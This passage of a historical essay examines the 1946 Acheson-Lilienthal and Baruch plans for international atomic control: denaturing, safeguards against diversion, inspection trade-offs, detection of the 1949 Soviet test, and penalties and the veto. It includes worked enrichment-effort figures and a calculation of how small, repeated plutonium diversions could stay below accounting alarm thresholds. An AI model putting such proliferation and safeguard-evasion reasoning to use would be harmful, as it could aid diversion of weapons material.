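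The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also focused mainly on the great powers. It promised that no major power would need to feel insecure, but it is not clear what a small country without any plants was supposed to do during the year of warning. The report did not settle what would happen to a government that seized a plant. Baruch took up the question of punishment when he revised the plan.

### The line between dangerous and safe work

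This arrangement depended on separating dangerous activities from safe ones. A state allowed to do too much could come close to building a bomb without breaking any rule, but restricting states too tightly would make the Authority the monopoly the consultants wanted to avoid.

Radioactive tracers were an easy case. Small research reactors were almost as easy, because they contained too little fissile material for a bomb and made new material too slowly. The consultants believed that even a country with a dozen or more of them would pose no real danger.

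Barnard and colleagues considered power reactors a "more marginal" case because a useful one would hold enough fissile material to be a concern. They still classed such a reactor as safe, with some supervision, if its fuel was denatured. Denaturing meant mixing the fissile material with another isotope so that it would still work as reactor fuel but, they hoped, not as an explosive. (Isotopes are forms of the same element that differ in mass, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them.) They wrote that no known method could make an effective explosive from denatured material without first removing the added isotope. They doubted that more ingenious methods would work, and thought them impossible without a very large scientific and technical effort.

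To make bombs from the fuel in such a reactor, a government would therefore have to shut the reactor down, remove the radioactive waste from the fuel, separate out the added isotope and build a weapons plant. The consultants thought it might take two or three years to make a small number of bombs this way.

They hedged these claims by acknowledging that future developments, not impossible in principle, might make denatured material usable in weapons. They expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move, and they wanted the Authority to keep re-examining it. They also noted that the safer power reactors would have to wait until the Authority had produced enough fuel for them, which would leave several years for further study.

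### The criticism of denaturing in spring 1946

Newspaper readers and politicians could not check any of this, because the technical details were secret. Time magazine called the statement about denaturing "cryptic" and the "heart & soul" of the plan. "Heart & soul" was an exaggeration, since the Authority would have owned the mines and production plants whether denaturing worked or not. According to the notes to Herken's book, Oppenheimer's explanation of denaturing at one briefing baffled the congressmen, who said they were sorry there was no simpler way to safeguard the peace.

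Groves called together twelve scientists connected with the Manhattan Project, including Oppenheimer and Thomas from the five consultants, to clear up confusion about denaturing. The State Department (1946) released their statement on 9 April, less than two weeks after publishing the consultants' report. The scientists wrote that a system of control based only on denaturing could not provide adequate safety, and that the consultants had never claimed it could.

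The scientists estimated that a country would need plants of the same general type as those at Oak Ridge, though smaller, to remove the added isotope. Building these plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take between one and three years. If the plants already existed, the processing would take only some months. The scientists warned against relying on denaturing for even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed.

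The twelve scientists did retreat from the consultants' position on one point. They said that in some cases denaturing would not completely prevent a country from making bombs, although it would make the bombs much less effective. They did not say which materials they meant. They still expected denaturing to play "a helpful part" within the larger plan.

Nuclear Policy 101 argues that several of the scientists already knew of bomb designs that might overcome the problem. Secrecy would have prevented them from saying so, and the public therefore had to judge the most technical part of the plan without the main evidence against it.

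### Why dilution works partly for uranium

Zaidi and Dafoe write that denaturing is not technically possible. That is too sweeping, because uranium and plutonium behave differently.

Uranium-238 works as a diluent because it absorbs neutrons that would otherwise split uranium-235, and most of the neutrons in a bomb do not have enough energy to split uranium-238. Enough of it in the mixture makes a practical bomb impossible. A country has to enrich the uranium again to undo the dilution.

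The difficulty is that most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning. Engineers measure this work in separative work units. An enrichment plant takes in uranium, called the feed, and splits it into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream with less. A plant of a given size can do a roughly fixed number of units in a year. The calculation uses a value function, in which x is the fraction of uranium-235:

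V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The work needed is the value of the product plus the value of the waste, minus the value of the feed, with each value multiplied by the number of kilograms of that material.

Suppose a country wants one kilogram of uranium with 90 per cent uranium-235, which is suitable for a bomb. It starts with natural uranium (0.711 per cent) and leaves 0.3 per cent in the waste. The uranium-235 going in must equal the uranium-235 coming out, so the plant needs (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = 218.25 kilograms of feed, and it leaves 217.25 kilograms of waste. The values are V(0.90) = 1.7578, V(0.003) = 5.7713 and V(0.00711) = 4.8689. The total is therefore:

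1.7578 + (217.25 × 5.7713) − (218.25 × 4.8689) ≈ 193 units

Now suppose the country stops at 20 per cent and does the rest later. In the second step it needs 4.63 kilograms of 20 per cent uranium to make one kilogram at 90 per cent. The other 3.63 kilograms come out at the natural level, and the plant can feed them back in at the start. Since V(0.20) = 0.8318, the second step takes:

1.7578 + (3.63 × 4.8689) − (4.63 × 0.8318) ≈ 15.6 units

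The first step has already used the other 177 units, or about 92 per cent of the total, even though 20 per cent is closer to natural uranium than to 90 per cent. Most of the work is removing uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of it for every atom of uranium-235, while uranium at 20 per cent has only four.

The same calculation works for uranium enriched to 4 per cent, which is typical of the fuel in many modern power reactors. The last column of the table assumes a plant just large enough to produce the desired amount from natural uranium in one year.

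| Starting material | Kilograms needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work still to do (units) | Time in the same plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 218 | 193 | 12 months |
| 4% uranium-235 | 27 | 50 | About 3 months |
| 20% uranium-235 | 4.6 | 15.6 | About 1 month |

These times leave out the work of rearranging the plant, turning the uranium into metal and building the bomb, so the real delays would be longer. Even so, diluting bomb material to 20 per cent gives very little protection against a country that already has an enrichment plant, though diluting it to 4 per cent gives more. Neither the consultants nor the twelve scientists published a figure for how far they would dilute it.

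Denaturing uranium delays a country mainly because, if it has no enrichment plant, it has to build one first. Building the plant accounted for most of the one to three years in the scientists' estimate.

This was a problem for the geographic balance, under which the Authority was supposed to put enrichment plants in several countries. A government that seized one of these plants and a stock of diluted uranium might start making bombs within months. This does not strictly contradict the consultants' estimate of a year or more, which was for making enough bombs to affect a war, but the first bombs could have come well before the year was up. The Authority could have gained time by storing the diluted uranium far from the enrichment plants. But the balance required each major host to have similar plants and stocks, which would have made it difficult to keep the two in separate countries.

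The delay also depended on how hard it was to build an enrichment plant. Barnard and colleagues thought enrichment plants would probably always be as bulky as those at Oak Ridge, but added that this was "not a law of nature". Countries later learned to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, which need much less space and electricity.

### Why dilution works poorly for plutonium

Bombs mainly use the isotope plutonium-239. The longer it stays in a reactor, the more of it turns into heavier isotopes, especially plutonium-240. The consultants hoped that these isotopes would make the plutonium unsuitable for weapons. According to Nuclear Policy 101, they can make up as much as 40 per cent of reactor-grade plutonium, which comes from ordinary power reactors.

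A mixture of plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 can still explode, because the fast neutrons in a bomb can split both isotopes. Plutonium-240 therefore does not dilute plutonium-239 the way uranium-238 dilutes uranium-235. It causes trouble mostly because it emits neutrons on its own. A bomb has to compress its plutonium very quickly, and a stray neutron may start the chain reaction too soon, so that the bomb blows itself apart early and releases less energy. Plutonium-240 also gives off heat, which makes the weapon harder to design.

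A better design can reduce these problems for a bomb-maker. Nuclear Policy 101 names two improvements, a hollow core and a core with a gap around it. Scientists had proposed both before the first atomic test but thought them too risky for the bombs they were preparing to use on Japan. American tests in the late 1940s showed that they worked. A country with such a design would not need to remove the plutonium-240, so plutonium would lack the delay that protects diluted uranium.

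In 1962 the United States tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium, underground in Nevada, with a yield of less than 20 kilotons. Jones (2013), in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium ...?*, writes that the government declassified the fact of this test in 1977 and released a few more details in 1994. People still dispute how much plutonium-240 the material contained. If it contained little, it may have been closer to ordinary bomb plutonium than to what a modern power reactor produces.

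The case against denatured plutonium rests on more than this one test. In *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons*, Jones (2018) argues that such plutonium can be used in weapons, though with some limitations. Physics supports his main point. So does the twelve scientists' admission in 1946 that denaturing sometimes only made a bomb less effective, since a weaker atomic bomb could still destroy much of a city.

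If denatured plutonium is usable in bombs, then a power reactor fuelled with it should be classed as dangerous. Uranium-235 diluted with uranium-238 is better fuel in this respect, but some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium while the reactor runs. Barnard and colleagues wrote that a safe power reactor would make no new fissile material unless someone added more uranium or thorium, but a reactor using this fuel would make some anyway. Slides that Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) prepared for the same lecture list nuclear power plants as "not so safe" on second thought.

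This is less of a problem for the small research reactors, which were safe mainly because they used and made so little material. The power reactors were much more valuable because the consultants had counted on them to open the industry to states and private firms. If the Authority had been created, it would probably have had to reclassify some power reactors after countries had already paid for them. Barnard and colleagues asked how the Authority could take back an activity it had once allowed, but left the answer to whoever wrote the treaty.

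## Detecting secret work and diverted material

An international inspectorate would have had to detect any diversion of material to weapons at plants that governments had declared, and to find clandestine plants that they had not. Good bookkeeping helps detect diversion, but inspectors would have had no records from a clandestine plant.

Barnard and colleagues had briefly discussed both problems while arguing for international ownership. The UN Atomic Energy Commission examined them stage by stage. On 31 July 1946 one of its committees asked its scientists whether effective control of atomic energy was possible. They answered in the UN's *Report of the Chairman of the Scientific and Technical Committee* (1946), dated 27 September, which appears in full in the Commission's first report, the *Report to the Security Council* (1946).

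### What the scientists found feasible

The scientists used only published information, which meant the pre-war scientific literature and what governments had released since Hiroshima. Much of the government material lacked the experimental details they needed to check it, but they thought the information was essentially accurate. They also thought it improbable, though not impossible, that somebody had made a secret discovery that would upset their analysis.

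They concluded only that nothing in the available scientific facts suggested that effective control was "not technologically feasible". They did not discuss whether it was politically feasible, and they recommended no particular system. A scientist could have agreed with them without knowing of any method that would catch a determined government.

In December, the Commission went further than the scientists. It declared that international control, the elimination of atomic weapons, and the protection of states that complied against violations by others were all feasible "scientifically, technologically, and practically". The scientists had not used the word "practically". The Soviet representative took no part in discussing the draft.

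### From the mine to the weapon

The UN Atomic Energy Commission judged each stage of production separately:

| Stage | Safeguards needed at a declared site | Chance of finding a hidden site |
|---|---|---|
| Mines and mills | Inspectors and guards, with their own weighing and chemical analysis | Distinctive features would help |
| Refineries and metal plants | The same, plus the right to shut the plant for a clean-out and a count | Lower than for mines, enrichment plants or reactors |
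| Enrichment plants | Management by the international agency | Distinctive features would help |
| Reactors | Licensing, inspection or agency management, depending on size and design | Distinctive features would help |
| Plants that extract plutonium | Agency management, except beside small research reactors | Distinctive features would help |
| Bomb manufacture | None, since weapons would be illegal | Almost none |

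The later a government diverts material from this process, the less work it has left to make a bomb. The scientists therefore worried more about stolen plutonium than stolen ore, but plutonium was harder to track.

Uranium mining was an ordinary industrial operation that moved a lot of rock. An inspector could weigh the ore, measure the uranium in a sample and compare the result with what reached the refinery. The Commission thought this would work well enough that the agency need not own the mines, although Barnard and colleagues had wanted the agency to own them. The main difficulty was that companies could also recover uranium from vanadium ore, old mine waste and the slag of metal works.

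At a refinery, some material always stays in the equipment or goes out with the waste. The scientists pointed out that a government could pass off a theft as a normal loss, so the Commission wanted inspectors to be able to stop the plant and clean it out. It also wanted them to be able to insist that the plant run efficiently, presumably because larger normal losses would make a theft easier to hide.

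The Commission did not trust the accounts once uranium reached an enrichment plant or a reactor. A reactor makes plutonium, for example, so inspectors could not weigh it at the start and would have to estimate the amount from how long the reactor had run and at what power. They could measure it properly only after a chemical plant had dissolved the used uranium, a process that workers had to run by remote control because of the radiation. The Commission therefore wanted the agency to appoint the managers of the most dangerous plants. It said it would want this even if the accounting improved greatly, because the work itself was so dangerous.

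Once the material was in a pure form, the agency would store and move it. At each transfer it would compare the amount shipped with the amount received, and it would schedule production so that little material was waiting anywhere. The UN Atomic Energy Commission had not yet discussed who would own the material. Its second report, dated 11 September 1947, gave the agency ownership of the dangerous plants and of uranium from the moment it left the ground.

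Making the bomb itself needed skilled people and special equipment but no large factory, so the Commission thought inspectors had almost no chance of finding the work. Control therefore had to stop a government from collecting the fissile material.

The scientists could not say how much material a government would have to collect to make a bomb. The governments that had built the bomb knew, but kept the figure secret. The only published figure was a 1941 prediction that the smallest amount that would explode was between 2 and 100 kilograms. The scientists estimated that the world had mined about a thousand tons of uranium in 1939, containing some 7,000 kilograms of uranium-235. By the 1941 prediction, that was enough for 70 to 3,500 bombs. An error of 1 per cent in the inspectors' accounts would be 70 kilograms, which might be enough for 35 bombs or too little for one.

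### How much plutonium can go missing

Inspectors check for diversion by drawing up a material balance, which works like a bank statement:

Missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If every measurement were perfect, the balance would always show zero missing material at a plant where none had been diverted. But if a plant handles 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its balance has an uncertainty of 1 per cent, the balance could be off by about 10 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants today, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6.

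The problem is worse than the comparison of 10 with 8 suggests. Suppose the 10 kilograms is one standard deviation, the usual measure of random error. A plant that had lost nothing would then show a gap of more than 10 kilograms, in one direction or the other, in about a third of years. Inspectors who accept a false alarm one year in twenty should raise the alarm when more than 16.4 kilograms is missing (1.645 standard deviations). A government that took 8 kilograms would set off this alarm only about one time in five. The inspectors would not have a 95 per cent chance of catching it unless it took 33 kilograms, which is enough for four bombs.

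Inspectors could lower the threshold for an alarm, but they would then accuse more governments that had done nothing wrong. Even if each plant had only one false alarm every twenty years, a system with twenty plants would have about one a year.

Better instruments help by reducing measurement uncertainty, which would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.24 per cent to detect a theft of 8 kilograms with the same confidence.

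Counting more often also helps. If the inspectors count every month, the plant handles only 83 kilograms between counts, and a 1 per cent error is 0.83 kilograms. They would almost certainly notice if 8 kilograms disappeared in a single month. A patient government could take two-thirds of a kilogram each month, which is below the monthly alarm level of about 1.4 kilograms. The inspectors would then have to add up the monthly results. If the measurement errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the chance of catching the theft over the year is about 87 per cent. But if the same scale is wrong in the same direction every month, the errors add up to the full 10 kilograms and the chance falls back to one in five. The real benefit would be smaller, because these figures leave out the difficulty of measuring what is still inside the plant at each count.

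Guards and radiation detectors can monitor the exits, and seals and cameras can show whether anyone has opened a store of material. These measures do not depend on subtracting one large number from another, and modern safeguards combine them with accounting. The Commission's proposal to put the agency's own people in charge of the plant served the same purpose, since a manager can see things that never appear in the accounts.

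### Finding a plant that nobody has declared

The UN Atomic Energy Commission wanted governments to report regularly to the agency, whose staff would combine the reports with other information to decide where to look. The staff would then need broad rights to travel and to survey each country from the ground and the air.

Inspectors could have looked for a reactor's heat and heavy shielding. Scientists calculated that a reactor burning one kilogram of uranium-235 a day gives off about a million kilowatts of heat, as much as burning 3,000 tons of coal a day. The reactors at Hanford stood behind concrete more than five feet thick.

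But a government that wanted only a few bombs could manage with much less than Hanford. A natural-uranium reactor makes roughly 0.8 kilograms of plutonium for every kilogram of uranium-235 it burns. To make 8 kilograms of plutonium in a year, it would need to burn about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, and by the scientists' figure it would give off some 27,000 kilowatts of heat. That is about a tenth of the first Hanford reactor's design power of 250,000 kilowatts. A secret reactor of that size would still need a river or a lot of air to cool it, but so would many ordinary factories and power stations. When Barnard and colleagues argued that the work was too large to hide, they were thinking of a programme that could affect a major war, and a secret effort to build a single bomb was harder to rule out.

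A secret plant also needs uranium, so the more accurate the accounts at the mines are, the harder it is to run one. The International Atomic Energy Agency's figure for the highly enriched uranium needed for a bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which a plant would need about 6 tonnes of natural uranium to produce. That is 0.6 per cent of a thousand tons, so an error of 1 per cent in the world's mining accounts could hide the raw material for a bomb. A government would still have to build a secret enrichment plant to use it, but it could also avoid the accounts by opening a secret mine.

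The Commission recognised that the right to search a country could be abused. It wanted the agency's privileges "very carefully defined to ensure against misuse", but did not settle on a definition.

### The transparency–security trade-off

Inspectors who are free enough to find a hidden reactor will also see airfields, arms factories and perhaps how poorly equipped the army is. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem, which they call the transparency–security trade-off, is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspection has to reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that the inspected state becomes easier to attack or outcompete.

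They put the argument into a model in which one state may secretly arm and the other watches it. In each period, a secret effort to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state detects the attempt with probability τ. S is what the two states together gain from a deal, and G is how much better off the cheat is with the new weapon than if the other state catches and punishes it. The factor δ, which is less than one, discounts the future. A deal without inspectors can hold only if:

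δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the most the cheat can lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is detected. The right side is what the cheat can expect to gain. A more valuable weapon (a higher G) or a quicker route to it (a higher λ) requires a higher τ. If spies and other national means cannot detect cheating that reliably, the states need inspectors.

Inspectors raise the detection rate, but they may also change S and G, because the inspecting state learns things that would help it in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of openness, it would do better to use this knowledge than to keep the agreement. The inspected state can foresee this and will refuse to open up that far. Sometimes the most inspection it can safely allow is too little to expose cheating, and then no deal is possible.

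The model also implies that if inspectors learned nothing except whether a state was arming, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. This depends on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that enough access can make detection almost certain. They think inspectors could have covered all of Iraq after 1991 at a modest cost compared with war. But the Soviet Union was about fifty times as large, and the Commission had concluded that inspectors could hardly ever find a hidden bomb workshop. In 1946 the necessary level of inspection may have been impossible even in a state with no other secrets to protect.

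### The Soviet Union in 1946

The trade-off was probably severe for the Soviet Union. It needed close monitoring, because a first bomb would have changed its position far more than a hundredth bomb. Its government controlled the press and kept secret much that Western countries published. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be riskier for such a state, especially at sites belonging to the armed forces or the security services. The secret police supervised the Soviet bomb project and used prisoners to build its plants.

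The United States could also have put the inspectors' findings to military use. It had atomic bombs and long-range aircraft, but its maps of Soviet industry were poor, and its planners relied heavily on captured German aerial photographs. Aerial surveys would have given them targets. The inspectors would have worked for an international agency, but Moscow could not be sure that their findings would be kept from the United States.

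Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party can ease the trade-off if it reports only whether a state is complying, but both sides must have confidence in it. In the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), Gromyko described the body proposed in the Baruch Plan as a sort of international trust under American control. He accepted inspection of plants producing atomic energy, as a supplement to a ban on atomic weapons. Visits to known plants would have helped detect diversion, but they would not have found clandestine plants. These visits were also less threatening than a search for hidden plants, because the host could move other secrets away from known sites before inspectors arrived. In a search, inspectors would need access to places the host wanted to keep closed.

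American officials had similar worries about their own secrets. Coe and Vaynman quote a 1951 Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) report that found more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US". The report recommended limiting inspections, even though they were the only way to be sure of Soviet compliance.

None of this proves that the Soviet Union refused because it feared exposure. It was also building a bomb, and a government with an illegal weapons programme has a reason to keep inspectors out. The refusal would have looked the same either way. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, which discusses more recent talks, adds that both sides must be seriously open to a deal before the details of verification matter. If Stalin had decided to have the bomb whatever the terms, gentler inspection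 would not have changed his mind.

### Where limited inspection was enough

The trade-off is easier to test on agreements that states did reach. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspectors. Shipyards built these ships in the open over several years, so spies and newspapers could count them. Governments could have slightly exceeded the tonnage limits undetected, but Coe and Vaynman found that the British Admiralty thought such small violations unimportant.

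The same powers failed to limit aircraft and armies. A factory that made airliners could switch to making bombers, so only inspectors could have verified compliance, and Britain refused to admit them. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Britain's refusal is good evidence for the argument because the country was not hiding a forbidden programme.

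Satellites later allowed states to monitor missile silos, as spies had allowed them to monitor battleships. Coe and Vaynman argue that American proposals for a freeze failed in 1964, while the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded in 1972, largely because satellite surveillance had improved in the meantime.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because the missiles travelled on mobile launchers that could evade satellites at night. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own plants on those terms. Later in the decade it proposed intrusive checks at a single production site, using a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

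But the Soviet side had changed as well. Its political leaders had come to believe that the military was using secrecy to cover up incompetence, so inspection now looked less dangerous to them. How severe the trade-off was therefore depends partly on who is judging it, and we risk deciding that it was mild simply because the two sides signed. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) gives more weight to domestic politics and argues that the uncertainty after a change of leaders can make arms control possible.

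The missile sensor had no obvious equivalent in 1946. Battleships and missiles are large, and one or two extra would not have mattered much. The American plan aimed at zero atomic bombs, so a few kilograms of diverted plutonium would have defeated it. Coe and Vaynman do agree with the Commission on where inspection works best. They conclude that a ban on producing fissile material needs less intrusive inspection than a ban on turning it into weapons, because the production plants are large, few and slow.

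### The Soviet test of August 1949

The United States learned of the first Soviet bomb without inspectors. In 1949 its air force was flying weather aircraft from Japan to Alaska with paper filters to catch radioactive dust blowing east from Asia. On 3 September one aircraft came back with a filter that was more radioactive than normal. Other aircraft then followed the radioactive cloud and collected more dust, and chemists at Tracerlab, a private company, separated out the radioactive elements.

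Chemists could date the dust by measuring the ratios between its radioactive elements. A nuclear explosion produces many such elements at the same moment, in known proportions, and each decays at its own rate. Half of any quantity of molybdenum-99 decays in less than three days, while barium-140 takes almost thirteen. Ten days after an explosion, the ratio of molybdenum-99 to barium-140 has fallen to about 14 per cent of its starting value, and after fifteen days to about 5 per cent. If several pairs of elements give the same date, the dust came from an explosion. A reactor makes these elements over weeks or months, so in dust from a reactor accident, different pairs would give different dates.

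A panel under Vannevar Bush reviewed the results on 19 September. It concluded that the dust was consistent with a bomb that had exploded somewhere over the Asian land mass between 26 and 29 August and was similar to the one the Americans had tested in New Mexico. Truman announced the explosion on 23 September, according to EBSCO.

Zaidi and Dafoe count nuclear tests among the things other countries can verify on their own, and think that work on AI would be harder to check this way. But the filters could detect a bomb only after it had gone off. They could not show how many more the Soviet Union had, or where it was making them. Its first plutonium production reactor had started up in June 1948, more than a year before the test. The method could also have missed a bomb, since a government does not have to test every design. The United States had used its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without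 testing one first.

In a memorandum dated 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

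## Punishment and the veto

An inspector who found a secret plant could report it but not close it. Barnard and colleagues had left open what other governments should do next. Wu (1972) writes in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, that Conant had told the consultants to leave penalties to the Security Council. The consultants expected a violation to end in war, but did not discuss who would start or lead it. Bernard Baruch wanted the treaty itself to set the punishment.

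### How Baruch came to write the policy

Truman chose Baruch in March 1946 largely because Congress trusted him. Many members feared losing atomic secrets. Baruch assured the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in writing that there would be no treaty and no disclosures without safeguards, and no agreement of any kind without the consent of Congress. The committee's chairman then promised to confirm him without a hearing.

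Ten days after Baruch's appointment, the State Department published the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Baruch resented this, because people might think the report was American policy and he was just a "messenger boy". He was satisfied only after Truman and Byrnes assured him that his views would count. Truman and Baruch later gave different accounts of how much authority Baruch had.

Baruch's advisers included two bankers, John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt, and a mining engineer, Fred Searls. Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to work under Baruch, partly because they wanted to stay free to criticise him. Hancock had not wanted the consultants anyway, since he thought scientists were too inflexible for politics. The scheme's designers therefore met its negotiators only occasionally.

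At one of these meetings they disagreed about sanctions, the penalties that other states would impose on a violator. Baruch's advisers complained that the consultants had designed only a warning device. Acheson and Lilienthal accepted the description, but answered that nobody could have absolute security. Their groups unanimously opposed sanctions, apparently because they thought sanctions were politically unworkable at the time.

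Baruch had also wanted to propose the abolition of all weapons. Byrnes told him that this would be "a serious mistake", and Wu suggests that Baruch may have insisted on strict punishment partly because he had to give up the larger plan. Baruch asked the military chiefs for advice, but it played no part in the decision. Dwight Eisenhower and Chester Nimitz, who headed the army and the navy, doubted that sanctions would work or that other countries would accept them, while Carl Spaatz of the air force favoured them.

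Truman approved the penalties and the rule against the veto. Asked about the veto on 20 June, six days after Baruch's speech, he endorsed "all the provisions which are in it" (Truman (1946), in *The President's News Conference*). He would not say whether the American position was final, because the coming negotiations might lead to an agreement.

### What Baruch changed

Baruch kept most of the consultants' scheme, including the Authority and the plan to spread its plants around the world. The table compares their report with his speech of 14 June, which *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) reproduces in full.

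| Subject | Barnard and colleagues, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The Authority owns or leases the deposits and does all the work | The Authority has "dominion" over the ore, and the form of control depends on the deposit |
| Plants that produce fissile material | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority manages them and owns what they produce |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority only | The Authority only |
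| Less dangerous work | States and firms, mostly under licence | The same, with as little interference as possible in existing business |
| Warning after a seizure | A year or more before a country has enough bombs to affect a war | 12 months before it has a bomb, perhaps much less |
| Punishment | Left open | The treaty fixes penalties for five violations |
| Veto | Left open | No veto to protect a violator |

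Zaidi and Dafoe write that Baruch shifted responsibility for mining and refining to private industry, probably in part to preserve companies' freedom. He did not go that far in his speech, where he called tight control of raw materials "a keystone of the plan", but he did drop the rule that only the Authority could mine uranium. This left room for private mines under the Authority's supervision.

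This change would have made cheating harder to recognise, because inspectors could no longer have treated every mine outside the Authority as a violation. An unlicensed mine would still have been a clear warning.

Acheson disliked compromises of this kind. On 2 November 1946 he spent three hours explaining his views to John Ross, an adviser to the American delegation at the United Nations. Ross wrote in *Memorandum of Conversation* that Acheson said international operation was essential in mining, in producing fissile material and in using it, and that covering only one or two of these steps was "simply worthless". In December the Commission took a view of mining closer to Baruch's.

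### From a violation to a punishment

Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties for five violations:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- possessing or separating bomb material illegally;
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
- setting up or running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms.

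Baruch called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" but named no penalties, leaving the nations to make them as serious as they wished. He also suggested punishing individuals, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg. Zaidi and Dafoe include atomic attack among the possible punishments. Baruch did not mention it in the speech, but Hancock had written about it privately in April.

Suppose the Authority's staff suspected a government of building a secret reactor. They would first have to find it, and a veto in the Security Council could not prevent that. The government could turn the inspectors away, but doing so would itself be a violation.

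In June 1946 the N.Z. Press Association's *Control of Atomic Energy* reported that the United States wanted no veto in the Authority, but Baruch's speech was about the veto in the Security Council. The Authority would run plants and issue licences every day, while the Council would act only when something went wrong.

The Americans explained in a memorandum of 12 July who would judge whether a government had broken the treaty. The Security Council would take up serious violations, including all five on Baruch's list, and no country would have a veto. The Authority would decide less serious cases itself. If a government ignored its decision, the Council could enforce it as a procedural matter, to which the veto did not apply.

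Under the Charter's ordinary rules, a permanent member could have vetoed a formal finding that its own reactor, or an ally's, threatened the peace. But it could not have stopped the Authority from telling everyone what it had found. According to a press account of the Commission's final meetings of 1946, in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the Commission's proposals for serious violations included reports to the treaty's members and the General Assembly as well as to the Security Council.

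Finally, someone would have to respond to the violation. The Council could order its members to cut off trade or use force, but under the ordinary rules a permanent member could veto either order. Even if an order was vetoed, governments could still end their own trade with the violator, leave the treaty, start making bombs again or go to war.

The Charter restricted the right to go to war. Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", which would not cover a response to a secret reactor. The Americans therefore suggested that the treaty could widen the definition of an armed attack to include some of the preparations for an atomic one. Governments could then have bombed a weapons plant before it had produced a weapon, without asking the Council. This would have avoided the veto, but each government would also have judged for itself when another was preparing to attack. By November,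 Acheson told Ross, Baruch's staff were trying to use Article 51 to get out of the argument over the veto.

### Baruch's case for fixed penalties

Baruch said it would be a "deception" not to admit that security depended on punishment. Countries had tried renouncing weapons without guarantees before, and it had failed. If they tried it again, the honest ones might give up their bombs and stop worrying while a dishonest one prepared for war.

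Baruch's advisers had been thinking about this since the spring. On 5 April, Oppenheimer visited Baruch's home and predicted that Americans would act quickly if another country broke the agreement. Hancock doubted this in *Memorandum of Conversation*. He wrote that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming before the war, but other countries had not prepared. He thought it would take "a lot of a strain on the moral fibre of America" to launch an atomic attack over a broken treaty, and he called this the crux of the issue.

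Baruch also warned the Commission that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might make a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he said. Governments would have less to argue about after a seizure if they had already agreed on the penalties. He conceded that presumably nobody would start a war with only one bomb, so the danger might have come somewhat later than the first bomb.

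Germany's rearmament does not fit this argument well. In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, which Germany had agreed by treaty to keep demilitarised. The Council of the League of Nations found Germany in breach less than two weeks later. No veto protected Germany, and nobody doubted the facts, but Britain and France were unwilling to fight. A list of penalties might have made it more embarrassing for them to do nothing, but war with Germany would have been just as destructive.

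### Why a great power could ignore the vote

Acheson thought that Baruch had led the United States into an "insoluble problem". He told Ross that no marshal or sheriff could automatically enforce the law against a great power. Americans had the Soviet Union in mind as the violator. If it broke the treaty, Acheson expected the world to divide almost at once into two blocs of roughly equal strength and go to war. He thought enforcement depended on whether the members were willing to fight, and he dismissed the rest as "paper talk".

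He made a similar point about punishing individuals. Governments could control opium because the people who broke the rules were private citizens, whom the police could arrest. A state that built a secret bomb would be very unlikely to arrest the officials who built it on its orders. The Nuremberg trials had been possible only because the Allies had defeated and occupied Germany.

Henry Wallace and the newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann also thought the veto was a distraction. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to take whatever action they thought necessary, including war, and a vote in the Security Council could not stop them. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was probably "strategically worthless", because the only real sanction was the threat of war.

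This argument is convincing when applied to a great power. The United States would also have disposed of its bombs by the time the system was complete, and the consultants had not planned an international stockpile. Punishing the Soviet Union would then have meant a conventional war against a country that had kept its large army while the United States sent its soldiers home. Baruch's list of violations would still have been useful, even without a change to the voting rule, because other governments would have known when they could stop relying on the treaty.

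### A small violator

Acheson set small countries aside because he did not consider them the problem, but under the American plan some of them might have had plants that could make bomb material.

Wu quotes one of the consultants, who had imagined such a case. The ruler of "Ruritania" sends soldiers to seize a plant that holds denatured fuel. He needs about a year to make a bomb. The other members get no satisfactory answer about their inspectors, so they go to war with ordinary weapons and attack the plant first.

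Baruch's proposals make more sense in the case of Ruritania. The great powers could defeat it with bearable losses, so its ruler would have reason to believe a threat of punishment. Penalties fixed in advance would also save some of the year that the governments might otherwise spend arguing.

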